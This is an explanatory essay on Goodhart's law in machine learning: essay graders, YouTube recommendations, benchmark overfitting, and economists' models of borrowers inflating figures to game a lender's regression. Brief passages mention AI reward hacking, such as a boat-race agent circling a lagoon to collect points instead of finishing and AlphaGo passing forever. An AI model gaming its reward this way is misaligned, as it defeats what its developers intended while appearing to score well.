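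A model in training differs from a hospital with a target, though a defender of the comparison might liken them because both change to improve a score that somebody sets. Hospital managers have aims of their own, know what the target is for, and can alter the record. In ordinary training with labelled examples, the model has no access to the labels, and only the training program changes its numbers. As the loss falls, predictions on new examples usually improve too, up to a point. If becoming a target were enough to spoil a measure, trained models would be useless. Thomas and Uminsky's conclusion therefore does not follow from the definition of training.

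The stroke example raises the same difficulty. The billing codes were a poor proxy for strokes before anyone trained a model on them, and training did not make them worse, so no statistical regularity collapsed under control. The developers used the wrong label, and a cruder method with the same label would have had the same fault. It is a good example of a misleading proxy, but Goodhart's law does not help explain it.

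Goodhart's law fits much better when the system judges people who can find out what it rewards. Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 American states used automatic essay graders, which relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Long words and long sentences may well go with better essays when students ignore the software, but once it sets the grade, a student can use long words without writing a better essay. Computer-generated gibberish that contained many sophisticated words scored well, but this proves only that the graders are easy to fool. The software also gave essays from students in mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, which suggests that some students had memorised passages to reuse. This is better evidence that students respond to the software, though nobody seems to have caught them doing it.

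People also react to recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next. In 2012, Google wrote on its blog that it took longer viewing on YouTube as a sign that people were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching. Sellers and video makers also buy fake clicks, followers and reviews to rank higher.

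Thomas's most striking example of gaming is weaker than it looks. In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected 84,695 videos and counted how many channels YouTube had recommended each one from. A video about the Mueller report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, with about 55,000 views, was an extreme outlier. Thomas wrote in her post that this strongly suggests RT had gamed the algorithm in some way, but the count shows only that YouTube recommended the video from unusually many channels. The paper more cautiously attributes the suspicion of manipulation to Chaslot.

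Recommendations can distort the data used to evaluate them even when nobody games them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that developers usually judge recommender systems by clicks and similar measures, which assume that what users do shows what satisfies them. It cites Wagner and colleagues' argument that algorithmic systems change what they are supposed to measure. If a site puts a video at the top of the page, more people click on it because of its position, and a model that learns from those clicks will then put similar videos at the top. This resembles the Lucas critique more than Muller's account of gaming, since the users are not trying to influence anything.

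So Thomas and Uminsky's claim has good support for systems whose subjects respond to the metric. They describe reward hacking as a matter of an algorithm's internal behaviour, as when a copy of the Go program AlphaGo learned to pass forever, and say they are mainly interested in mixtures of human and algorithmic behaviour. Their argument is therefore narrower than their general statement about deep learning suggests. Even for these mixtures, they don't compare an algorithm with a human organisation using the same metric, so their description of the problem as "heightened" is a plausible guess. It may well be right for YouTube, where one scoring rule applies to a huge number of viewers at once.

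### Overfitting and worn-out benchmarks

Another argument is that Goodhart's law applies to training even when nothing reacts to the measure. It starts from overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training examples along with the general pattern. Suppose 5 per cent of the photographs in a skin-cancer collection carry the wrong diagnosis. A model that had learned to diagnose perfectly would agree with the labels 95 per cent of the time. To score any higher, it has to learn the mistakes, so each gain beyond 95 per cent makes its diagnoses less accurate even though the photographs have not changed.

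Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, connected overfitting with Goodhart's law in a 2022 post. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats overfitting as an instance of the law. Its mathematical results, which are close to those of Majka and El-Mhamdi, do not support the idea that optimising harder is always worse, because the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed.

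The same paper suggests that the strong form of the law, in which higher scores go with worse results, may apply to nearly any algorithm that changes the complex environment it operates in, whether or not it uses machine learning. Tests on stored data would miss this because stored data do not change in response to the algorithm. If that is right, Thomas and Uminsky have good reason to worry about YouTube, but the danger comes from its effect on the world rather than from machine learning.

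Overfitting is also easier to detect than the problem in the hospital case. Developers set aside some examples, train on the rest and compare the model's scores on the two sets. The examples they set aside serve the same purpose as the patient survey did for the hospitals. They stop being informative once people optimise against them, as researchers competing on a public benchmark do.

Suppose 100 research teams each build a model that can answer 80 per cent of a certain kind of question, and all test their models on the same 400 questions. Luck will shift each score by about 2 points either way. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 100 will score about 85 per cent, and its makers will announce a 5-point improvement that does not exist, even if no team cheats or trains on the test. This is the regressional effect from Manheim and Garrabrant's list, and people produce it by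 choosing which model to publish.

A metric can also lose validity as the models it scores change. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), which is about scoring the explanations that AI systems give for their answers, cites both Thomas and Uminsky and Bevan and Hood. It describes a hypothetical score that tracked explanation quality well among the first systems researchers tested. Developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score. The first systems no longer represent the new ones, so the old evidence for the score no longer applies, and its validity can "wear off". Landgrebe and Smith list some of the ways this happens to benchmarks. Developers train on public data that include the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to please its raters. Leaked test items are the simplest case, since the model can recall answers instead of working them out.

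*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) takes a more sociological view, citing Campbell and Strathern. Once funders, engineers and product managers all use a metric, it becomes part of their social world, and research programmes can grow up around it. The paper therefore questions scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. These predictions assume that the performance metric keeps its meaning. The argument gives researchers a reason to keep checking their metrics, as Gorcenski advises, but it does not show that any particular metric has lost its meaning.

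The comparison with hospitals holds for benchmarks because researchers' careers depend on scores. A research team choosing what to publish is in much the same position as Muller's surgeons choosing whom to operate on. The comparison also gives the data scientists' essays a clearer use than the definition of deep learning does.

### Remedies

Thomas and Uminsky propose three remedies: using several metrics instead of one, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the metrics affect.

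For the first, they quote a Harvard Business Review article by Andrew Likierman, who argues that several metrics are harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. His other example, the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank, measured performance over three time horizons. These examples show that firms adopted the idea, but not that gaming fell as a result.

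Muller is more sceptical of adding metrics. He says in his first chapter that organisations disappointed by their metrics typically add more, and that the resulting "cascade of data" becomes less and less useful while taking up more time. The two positions are easier to reconcile when a firm has a single crude measure, as Clifford Chance did, than when it already has dozens. Thomas and Uminsky also warn against reducing the measures to one score.

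That warning is hard to follow during training, because training reduces a single number. A developer who cares about accuracy, politeness and speed has to combine them into one weighted sum, and training can then make the model faster but less polite whenever that lowers the sum. The warning is easier to follow when deciding whether to release the model, because developers can use metrics they kept out of training, as long as they don't tune the model against those too.

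Manheim lists tactics for organisations that include keeping a metric secret and choosing it after the work is done. He worries that employees would find both unfair. That concern doesn't apply to a model, and a hidden test set is already a secret metric. But the secrecy constrains the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to the test.

To support the use of qualitative accounts, Thomas and Uminsky cite Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of the New York Times, who argues that a company cannot know in advance which numbers will capture what users experience, and so has to ask them. They see the same thinking in proposals for "model cards", which describe a model's intended uses and limits along with its test results. On involving affected people, Thomas says that most teachers could have foreseen the effects of judging them mainly by pupils' test scores. Muller also advises involving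 them, but he points out in the podcast that although practitioners know best what matters, every hour they spend designing metrics is taken from their work.

Thomas and Uminsky quote at length from Tom Slee's 2019 chapter *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI*, which proposes rules instead of better metrics. Slee argues that "if subjects follow their incentives then the algorithm ceases to function as designed". To stay accurate, he says, an algorithm needs guardrails, which are outside rules that limit how the people it judges may respond to it, such as a ban on fake reviews. The passage supports Thomas and Uminsky's claim that AI heightens the risks of metrics, but only for systems whose subjects react to being judged.

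Slee also applies the reasoning about incentives to the algorithm's owner. A company will be tempted to write guardrails that suit its business, whether or not they keep the algorithm working as intended. His example is Facebook's News Feed. Fake followers and inflammatory posts may make the feed a worse guide to what people value, but activity on the site earns money, so Facebook has mixed reasons to restrict such activity. Slee suggests that journalists could deal better with the feed's ethical problems because they do not share Facebook's financial incentives.

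## Goodhart's own paper with Hennessy on machine learning

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider working out in advance how people will distort their data and adjusting the predictions to account for it, whereas Slee wanted outside rules to limit how people respond to an algorithm. The paper is a short piece of economic theory with no data. It starts from Goodhart's 1975 sentence about statistical regularities and cites nothing by Strathern.

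### Two warnings about learning from the past

Lenders use machine learning to predict which companies will default and to score consumers, and insurers use big data to forecast what they will pay out. Hennessy and Goodhart think these uses bring machine learning "directly into tension" with Goodhart's law, and they quote two earlier warnings by economists.

In their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*, John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, distinguish uncertainty that people can resolve, by looking something up or calculating the odds as in roulette, from radical uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds. They warn that a set of past data "does not yield a basis for calculating a future probability distribution", and that big data increases the danger of acting as if it did. According to Athenarium, a blog that summarises the book, Kay and King think Goodhart's law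 best captures how people's responses to a policy can undo the assumptions behind it.

Kay and King accept that data-heavy models work in limited settings, and a review in the New Statesman (2020) gives insurers as an example. Hennessy and Goodhart, however, list insurance among the uses that conflict with Goodhart's law, presumably because policyholders can also change what they report.

The other warning comes from Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who uses machine learning in his own research. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he replied to writers who hope that AI could replace markets or even run a planned economy, and he saw three obstacles. The first is that complex neural networks need around ten million labelled examples, while the American economy produced 292 reliable quarterly observations between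 1947 and 2019. The second is that machine learning is subject to the Lucas critique. The third is that people have private knowledge they have no reason to reveal truthfully, as when professors in his department hide that they would not much mind teaching the large new course.

Fernández-Villaverde illustrates the Lucas critique with the gap between business and economy fares from Philadelphia to Boston. Given enough sales data, a machine learning model could estimate how many travellers will pay for business class at each price. But some travellers buy economy tickets and hope for a free upgrade. American Airlines once tightened its upgrade rules in a way that hurt passengers who take many cheap flights. Travellers like him, who buy expensive tickets to Europe, then faced less competition for free upgrades and had less reason to pay for business class to Boston. The old data cannot show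 how much less, because nobody in them had faced the new rules. An airline can experiment with its rules, but only occasionally if it wants to keep its customers, and a central bank cannot change interest rates just to see what happens.

Fernández-Villaverde concluded that data from before a policy change are useless without a structural model, meaning an economic model that specifies what people want, what they can do and what they know, so that researchers can calculate how they would respond to a new policy. He repeated the argument in a 2021 article, *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?*, where he answered the title's question with no. Hennessy and Goodhart present their paper as an example of how to follow his advice within machine learning. For them, the new policy is publishing a prediction model, and the structural part describes what it costs people to distort their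 data.

### Ridge and Lasso

The machine learning in the paper is penalised regression, which is far simpler than the neural networks behind language models. It begins with a linear model:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here ŷ is the predicted outcome, the x's are covariates, and b₀ is the intercept. Every other b is a slope, which is how much the prediction changes when its covariate rises by one unit.

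The oldest way to choose these coefficients is ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors on past cases with known outcomes. With many covariates and few cases, some of the coefficients it finds will reflect accidents in the data. If there are more covariates than cases, it has no unique solution, because many sets of coefficients fit the past cases perfectly.

Penalised regression adds a charge for large slopes. Ridge regression minimises

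sum of squared errors + λ(b₁² + b₂² + …)

and Lasso regression minimises

sum of squared errors + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

where λ is a number that the statistician chooses. The intercept is free of charge in both. A larger λ means smaller slopes, so each λ corresponds to a cap on the sum in the brackets, and Hennessy and Goodhart switch between the two descriptions. They write t for the cap.

The Lasso penalty drops weak covariates from the model, while the Ridge penalty keeps every covariate but with a smaller slope. Suppose two covariates are unrelated, the squared values of each sum to 100, and least squares gives them slopes of 2 and 0.1. With λ = 25, Ridge reduces both slopes by a fifth, to 1.6 and 0.08. Lasso subtracts 0.125 from each and stops at zero, which leaves 1.875 and 0.

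Shrinking the slopes makes a model slightly wrong on average, but it makes the estimates depend less on which cases happened to be in the data. With a well-chosen λ, predictions for new cases improve overall. Statisticians can also justify the penalties as prior beliefs. Ridge gives the most probable slopes for someone who, before seeing any data, expected them to follow a bell curve around zero.

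### How far people inflate their data

Hennessy and Goodhart imagine a past cohort and a future cohort. Nobody in the past cohort distorted their data, so the statistician has accurate covariates and outcomes for them. The statistician fits a penalised regression to these data and publishes the model. Members of the future cohort read it and can then change their covariates before the statistician sees them. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move first and the other side responds.

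Suppose a lender uses small firms' year-end cash to predict a score for how reliably they will repay. In past data, each extra £10,000 of cash went with 2 more points. A firm can raise its predicted score by borrowing money for a few days over the new year. This increases the covariate, year-end cash, without improving the firm's ability to repay.

If x is a firm's true cash, in units of £10,000, and a is the amount it adds, the lender sees x + a. The firm chooses a to make its predicted outcome, minus the cost of the manipulation, as large as possible. Hennessy and Goodhart first suppose that the cost depends on the absolute size of the change:

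cost = (c/γ)|a|^γ

The parameter c scales the cost of manipulation, and γ, which must be greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises with distortion. When γ is 2, the cost is quadratic, so doubling the distortion quadruples the cost.

A firm gains b points for each unit it adds, however much it has already added. Its extra cost for the next unit is c·a^(γ−1), which keeps rising. It stops when the two are equal, so

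a = (b/c)^(1/(γ−1))

With quadratic costs this is b/c. If the slope is negative, as it might be for debts, the firm reduces the covariate by the corresponding amount.

With a slope of 2 and c = 4, every firm adds 0.5, or £5,000. This raises the lender's prediction by 2 × 0.5 = 1 point and costs the firm (4/2) × 0.5² = 0.5 points, so the firm gains half a point overall. A lender who applies the published model to the inflated figures overestimates every firm by 1 point.

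This overestimate is Goodhart bias. In general, each covariate adds its slope times the manipulation to the bias, which comes to

(1/c)^(1/(γ−1)) · |b|^(γ/(γ−1))

The contribution is always positive, because people raise the covariates that help them and lower those that hurt them.

### Why the bias resembles a penalty

With quadratic costs and the same c for every covariate, the formula reduces to

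Goodhart bias = (b₁² + b₂² + …)/c

Ridge caps the sum in brackets at t, so the bias equals t/c, where c is the cost parameter. In the earlier example with two covariates, least squares gave slopes of 2 and 0.1, so with c = 4 the bias would be about 1.00. Ridge with λ = 25 reduces it to about 0.64. A penalty added only to prevent overfitting would also make the model less rewarding to game.

The link with Lasso appears when costs become very steep. Set c = 1 and let γ grow:

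| γ | Added at slope 2 | Bias at slope 2 | Added at slope 0.5 | Bias at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 1.07 | 2.14 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

When γ is large, adding less than one unit costs almost nothing and adding more than one unit is extremely costly. People therefore add about one unit for any nonzero slope. The bias from each covariate approaches the absolute value of its slope, and the total approaches |b₁| + |b₂| + …, the sum that Lasso limits.

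In a longer abstract for the paper, in London Business School's online repository, Hennessy and Goodhart say that this gives Ridge and Lasso a micro-foundation, an explanation in terms of what individuals choose to do. The published version more modestly calls tighter penalties a "rough method" of reducing the bias. That seems right, because the result for Ridge requires every covariate to be equally easy to change, and an applicant can open a bank account much more easily than change a date of birth. The formula for the bias can allow for this by giving each covariate its own c. Ordinary Ridge penalizes every slope at the same rate, so it shrinks the useful slope on age as readily as the slope on the number of accounts. The result for Lasso is even narrower, because the cost of changing a covariate must jump at exactly one unit for every covariate, and the size of a unit depends on how the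 statistician measures it.

If the model was right on average for the past cohort, manipulation adds the square of the bias to the mean squared error, so the lender's 1-point bias adds 1. Statisticians normally choose λ by cross-validation, which tests the model in turn on different held-back parts of the data. According to the repository abstract, standard cross-validation fails to detect Goodhart bias. All the data come from the past cohort, who had not seen the model, so the test would look fine until the lender started using it.

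### Correcting the prediction

A statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can remove the bias without a tighter penalty. With absolute costs, every firm adds 0.5 whatever its true balance, so every prediction is 1 point too high. The statistician can leave the slope at 2 and lower the intercept by 1. The firms still face a slope of 2, so they still add 0.5, but the predictions now match those the model would have made from accurate data. Hennessy and Goodhart call this property manipulation-proof, meaning that manipulation no longer biases the predictions, though the firms manipulate as much as before.

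In many cases it is more realistic to suppose that the cost depends on the size of the change relative to the true figure. The paper's example is financial statements. A large company can presumably hide a £50,000 overstatement more easily than a corner shop can. Hennessy and Goodhart model this as

cost = (c/γ)|a/x|^γ · x

where x is positive. People now change each covariate by the same percentage. With quadratic costs, a slope of 2 and c = 4, every firm inflates its cash by 50 per cent. A firm with two units of cash reports three, and its prediction is 2 points too high, while a firm with ten units gets a prediction 10 points too high. Lowering the intercept cannot fix errors of different sizes, so the slope has to change.

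A lower slope, however, also changes how much firms inflate. If the published slope is s, firms inflate by a fraction s/4, and each unit of true cash adds s(1 + s/4) to the prediction. The statistician needs this to equal the slope of 2 from the accurate data:

s + s²/4 = 2

The solution is s = −2 + √12, or about 1.46. Firms then inflate their reported cash balances by about 37 per cent, and 1.46 × 1.37 is again about 2. The equation's other solution is about −5.46, but a statistician would discard it because firms would then report negative cash balances.

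When the slope is negative, the equation can have no solution. If the covariate is debt and the slope is −2, the equation becomes s + s²/4 = −2, which has no real solution. Firms hide more debt as the lender publishes a steeper penalty for it. At s = −1, they hide a quarter of their debt, and each true unit lowers the prediction by 0.75. At s = −2, they hide half, and each unit lowers it by 1. At s = −3, they hide three quarters, and the effect falls back to 0.75. Beyond s = −2, firms hide so much more debt that a harsher penalty has less effect. With c = 4, no published slope can therefore make a unit of true debt lower the prediction by more than 1.

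This also shows what Hennessy and Goodhart mean when they say that slopes shift downward. Positive slopes move towards zero and negative slopes move away from it. For example, a slope of −0.75 in the accurate data has to become −1 (or −3, the other solution) to have the same effect once firms hide some of their debt. Hennessy and Goodhart note that the equation may have no solution or more than one, but they do not say what a statistician should do in those cases.

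Hennessy and Goodhart also read the corrections as predictions about real data. If people start to manipulate a model's covariates and costs are absolute, a regression on later data should find a lower intercept. If costs are relative, it should find lower slopes. The paper does not test this, but it suggests that a lender might not need to know the costs. In the absolute case, the lender could wait for the next cohort to repay or default and then refit the model. Everyone's reported cash would be 0.5 higher and their repayment no better, so the new intercept would automatically be 1 lower. In the relative case, leaving penalties aside, repeated refitting would overshoot and then settle, with the slope going from 2 to 1.33, then 1.5, then 1.45, and approaching 1.46. But it can take years to find out who repays a loan, and the lender's predictions would be wrong in the meantime.

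### A general procedure

The two corrections depend on formulas for particular costs. Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a procedure that could work more widely:

1. Pick a candidate set of coefficients.
2. Change the past data to what people would have reported if they had faced those coefficients.
3. Measure the errors on the altered data, and choose the candidate that makes the errors, plus any penalty, smallest.

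Ordinary regression compares candidate models on fixed data. In Hennessy and Goodhart's method, the data change with each candidate, so a model that would lead to heavy manipulation is tested on heavily manipulated data. This is the structural model that Fernández-Villaverde asked for, because testing each candidate includes calculating how people would respond to it.

For absolute costs, the procedure gives the same result as the formula, with unchanged slopes and a lower intercept. For relative costs, it gives the equation for s exactly only when there is no penalty. With a penalty, the results differ because the formula starts from slopes that the statistician penalised on accurate data, whereas the procedure penalises the published slopes, which are different. According to the repository abstract, the procedure is proven manipulation-proof for both kinds of cost, which slightly overstates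 the result for relative costs with a penalty.

Unlike the formula, the procedure still gives an answer when the equation has no solution. In the debt example, no published slope has an effect stronger than −1, so the candidate whose effect comes closest to −2 is a slope of −2. A statistician who ignored manipulation would have published the same slope, and firms would still hide half their debt. The procedure finds the best available model, but its predictions are no longer manipulation-proof.

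Some computer scientists had looked for ways to fit a model that give people no reason to misreport the training data. Hennessy and Goodhart stress that they do not try to make people tell the truth. In their setting the past data are already accurate, and the statistician expects people to distort the later data and corrects for it.

### Wasted effort

Once the lender has lowered the intercept, each firm spends 0.5 to add to its balance and receives the same prediction it would have received if no firm had added anything. Yet no firm gains by stopping alone. A firm that reported its true balance would save 0.5 but lose a full point from its prediction, because the lower intercept applies to everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an economy trapped in an inefficient equilibrium.

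The size of the waste depends on the slopes. With quadratic absolute costs, each person spends

(b₁² + b₂² + …)/(2c)

which is half the size of the bias before correction. A statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to consider this expense, since other people pay it. Hennessy and Goodhart compare this statistician with a social planner who uses Ridge and wants to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and manipulation costs. They prove that the planner always chooses a larger λ.

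The proof relies on the fact that raising λ slightly above the statistician's choice, which minimizes prediction error, barely changes the error but immediately reduces people's costs. In the example, cutting the slope by 5 per cent, from 2 to 1.9, reduces each firm's spending by almost 10 per cent, from 0.5 to about 0.45. Some reduction in the slope is therefore worthwhile if the planner gives the firms any weight, however little.

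This is a better economic argument for Ridge than the one about bias. A statistician can remove the bias without any penalty by moving the intercept, but that doesn't reduce the waste. The expense per person is also proportional to the sum of squared slopes, so a planner who adds it to the squared errors is running a Ridge regression, even with so much past data that overfitting is no concern. Hennessy and Goodhart don't suggest how to get a private lender to use the planner's λ.

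Their last result concerns model averaging, the common practice of fitting several models and averaging their predictions. One version, called bagging, fits a model to each of many random samples drawn from the same data. Another combines different methods, such as Ridge and Lasso. For linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the slopes.

Suppose one model has slopes of 2 and 0 on two covariates, and another has slopes of 0 and 2. With quadratic absolute costs and c = 4, either model alone would lead each person to incur a cost of 0.5. Averaging the models gives slopes of 1 and 1, so each person changes each covariate by 0.25, at a total cost of (1² + 1²)/8 = 0.25, half as much. The cost falls because it is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes, which is 2 for the average and 4 for either model alone.

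For two models with the same sum of squared slopes, the saving grows with the distance between them. Hennessy and Goodhart say that the saving is at most one half, which occurs when the models use entirely different covariates. This limit holds as long as the models do not give any covariate opposite signs, because opposite slopes would cancel and increase the saving. Lasso models often use different covariates because Lasso drops many of them, but Ridge models almost never do.

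The example leaves out accuracy. If the two covariates are nearly interchangeable, such as a firm's average balance in November and in December, either model predicts about as well as the average of the two, so averaging saves firms money with little effect on accuracy. If only the first covariate matters, the average predicts worse than the first model, and a lender would have to weigh this against the firms' savings. Statisticians mostly average models to make predictions more stable, so for them the lower cost of manipulation would be a side effect.

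### What the corrections depend on

Each of these results relies on the statistician knowing c, the cost to people of distorting their data. An error in c biases the predictions. If the lender believes that c is 4 when it is really 2, firms add 1 unit instead of the 0.5 the lender expects, and the predictions for them rise by 2 points. The lender subtracts only 1 point, so half of the bias remains.

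The cost of cheating is also the kind of private knowledge that, in Fernández-Villaverde's view, people have no reason to disclose. He considered this the hardest of his three obstacles. An applicant who can borrow cheaply for a few days, for example, gains by keeping quiet about it. Hennessy and Goodhart don't need people to report their covariates truthfully, but only because they assume that the statistician already knows the costs of cheating.

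They also assume in their main results that the costs are the same for everyone. If some firms cannot or will not inflate their balances, the lower intercept still deducts a point from each of them. In models by other economists that allow for unequal costs, the bias cannot be removed completely.

The assumption of equal costs also means that manipulation destroys very little information. With absolute costs, every firm's reported cash rises by the same 0.5, so the firm with the most cash still reports the most, and a lender with enough money for 100 loans would choose the same 100 firms with or without the correction. Only the general level of the predictions is wrong. This matters to a lender that uses them to set interest rates or approves every firm above a fixed score, but it is much milder than the collapse of the M3 equation, which officials could not repair by subtracting a constant.

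Another assumption is that the outcome does not respond to what people do. This is reasonable for cash that a firm borrows for a few days. But suppose firms respond to the model by keeping more cash all year, and the extra cash helps them survive a bad month and repay. Then the 2 points per unit in the past data may be a causal effect. If so, a firm that adds 0.5 becomes 1 point more reliable, and a lender that has lowered the intercept will underestimate its reliability by 1 point. Whether the correction is right depends on whether the covariate causes the outcome, which past data on cash and repayment may not reveal.

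The paper also covers only linear models, where everyone faces the same slope. In a neural network, the effect of more cash might depend on a firm's age, debts and existing balance, so each firm would have its own best manipulation. The three-step procedure could in principle handle this, but the statistician would have to recalculate every firm's response for each candidate model. Responses can also change abruptly. If a lender approves loans above a cut-off, firms just below it have a strong reason to inflate their figures, and firms far above it have none. Hennessy and Goodhart cite computer science work on classifiers, which deals with yes-or-no decisions like this one, and note that people use different strategies there. They say that they have explored only standard techniques and that "much remains to be done".

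These assumptions make the model quite different from Kay and King's warning, which Hennessy and Goodhart say they wanted to express formally. In the model, the future differs from the past in one way that the statistician can calculate. The link between true covariates and outcomes stays the same, the noise follows a known bell curve, and everybody responds optimally to a published formula. Kay and King worried about cases where nobody knows what will change. The model is better seen as a version of the Lucas critique with a solution, because it shows what a statistician would need to know to keep using old data after people start to react.

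The 2023 model also doesn't closely match the events that led Goodhart to state his law. Its agents manipulate only to get a more favorable prediction, whereas the firms that added to M3 were after interest. Its statistician wants only to predict accurately and, unlike the officials Goodhart has described, is not tempted to make the results look good.

### Accurate predictions and good behaviour

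Although its title refers to machine learning, the paper is about people gaming a model. The regression's loss function measures prediction error, which is what the statistician cares about, and its training data are accurate. The problem arises afterwards, when people change what they report, whereas in the CoastRunners boat race the problem was the score itself.

Hennessy and Goodhart cite Brückner and Scheffer's work on prediction when an opponent can alter the data. They also cite the 2016 paper in which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced strategic classification, a field of computer science that studies classifiers whose subjects change their data in response. Hennessy and Goodhart cite no work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend and is where most discussion of reward hacking takes place.

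One could translate the model into those terms, with the trained system as the agent, its exploit as the manipulation and the developers as the statistician. But the correction for absolute costs would then achieve nothing. If developers subtracted a constant from every boat's score, circling in the lagoon would still score higher than finishing the race, and training would still favour it. The lender can be satisfied with accurate predictions even if firms keep borrowing money over the new year, but the boat's developers need it to stop circling, and knowing exactly how inflated its score was would not stop it.

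The planner is closer to the developers' position because the planner cares about what people do as well as how well the model predicts. The planner makes the slopes smaller so that people gain less by inflating a covariate. In the boat race, this would mean giving fewer points for each target, which would make the lagoon less attractive only if the reward also included something for finishing.

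## Other economists' models of manipulated scores, and a field experiment in Kenya

Hennessy and Goodhart could repair their lender's predictions because every firm in their model found it equally easy to cheat. Suppose instead that one firm finds it easier than another. Each has £10,000 in cash, counted as 1, and the lender publishes a slope of 2. With quadratic costs, a firm inflates its reported cash by the slope divided by its cost parameter c. The firm with c = 1 adds 2 and reports 3, while the firm with c = 4 adds 0.5 and reports 1.5. Leaving out the intercept, their scores are 6 and 3, although accurate reports would give both 2. Lowering the intercept reduces both scores equally, so the 3-point gap remains.

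A smaller slope narrows the gap between the firms' scores. With a slope of 1, the firms add 1 and 0.25, report 2 and 1.25, and receive scores of 2 and 1.25. Halving the slope cuts the gap from 3 to 0.75 because the slope affects both how much firms add and how many points each added unit brings. But the score now reflects only half of the real difference between firms with different true balances.

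### How far to flatten the slope

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call information of this kind "muddled", since a high reported figure may mean that a firm has a lot of cash or that it can easily cheat. In *Improving Information*, published in full in the Journal of the European Economic Association in 2022, they conclude that a decision-maker who can commit to a rule should give such data less weight than the data seem to justify.

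A simple version of their setting shows why. Suppose one unit of true cash goes with one point of the outcome, so the slope in clean data is 1. True cash and the ease of cheating, 1/c, each have a variance of 1 across firms and are unrelated to each other. The lender publishes a slope b and sets the intercept so that predictions are right on average. A slope below 1 understates real differences in cash, which adds (1 − b)² to the mean squared error. Unequal cheating adds b⁴, because each firm inflates its balance by b/c and the lender multiplies that amount by b.

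| Published slope | Error from understating real differences | Error from unequal cheating | Total | Slope that a regression on the resulting data would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the lender publishes the clean slope of 1, its predictions are no better than if it had ignored cash. At 0.68, a regression on the new data finds the same slope that the lender published, so a lender who keeps refitting the model has no reason to change it. But a slope of 0.59 gives the most accurate predictions, because it makes cheating less worthwhile and the improvement in the data outweighs the loss from underusing them.

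Once costs differ, then, accuracy alone is a reason to flatten the slope, which it was not in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

The lender may find it hard to stick to 0.59. Once firms have responded to that slope, a regression on their data gives 0.74, and a lender who wants the best predictions this year will be tempted to use it. Firms that expect this will inflate their balances accordingly. Frankel and Kartik cite Google's search results, Amazon's product rankings and government programmes that target aid as cases where the decision-maker can commit to a weight. Lenders who use credit scores and colleges that use test scores have to compete, and the market settles on the weight that fits the data, 0.68 in this example. For these competitive markets, Frankel and Kartik consider whether government policy or collusion could make the allocations more accurate.

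Most scores use several covariates, and shrinking all their weights equally is rarely best. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (American Economic Journal: Microeconomics, 2025) extends the idea to several covariates, some of which are easier to distort than others. Ball finds that the most accurate rule underweights some covariates to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others to compensate.

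A simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), designed to show how standard methods can fail, illustrates both adjustments. The outcome depends on three covariates with weights of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first is the easiest to change, and people with more of it find cheating ten times easier. The corrected rule reduces the first weight to about 0.5 and raises the second from 0.1 to 0.54. The second covariate tends to be high when the first is high and is harder to fake, so it can replace some of the lost information.

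In this simulation, ordinary least squares has a mean squared error of 0.27 when nobody manipulates their data and 3,961 when people do. The corrected rule's error is 9.2 on unmanipulated data and 1.9 on manipulated data. Lasso, which Hennessy and Goodhart recommended as a rough protection, can make the problem worse. In another simulation, one covariate predicts better and the other is harder to fake. Lasso first drops the one that is harder to fake, because it doesn't account for the difficulty of manipulation.

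### When cheating helps the lender

Manipulation does not always harm prediction. One of the two firms with true cash of 1 can borrow cheaply over the new year, perhaps because its bank trusts it. That firm may also be more likely to repay, in which case its higher score is partly deserved. Björkegren and colleagues compare such cases to Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, in which an action that is easier for some people than for others lets an observer tell them apart. In one of their simulations, manipulation improves the predictions of even an ordinary regression.

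Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, find a different way for a lender to benefit. (Hennessy is Goodhart's co-author on the 2023 paper.) Their lender uses one covariate to estimate each borrower's chance of repaying, and then charges the interest rate that gives it the same expected return as a safe investment. Suppose that the safe rate is zero and that the lender recovers half of a loan that goes bad. Raising a borrower's estimated chance of repaying from 50 to 60 per cent then lowers the interest rate from 50 to 33 per cent, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the rate only from 12.5 to 5.6 per cent. Weaker borrowers therefore gain more from the same improvement in their estimated chances, and in the model they inflate their figures more.

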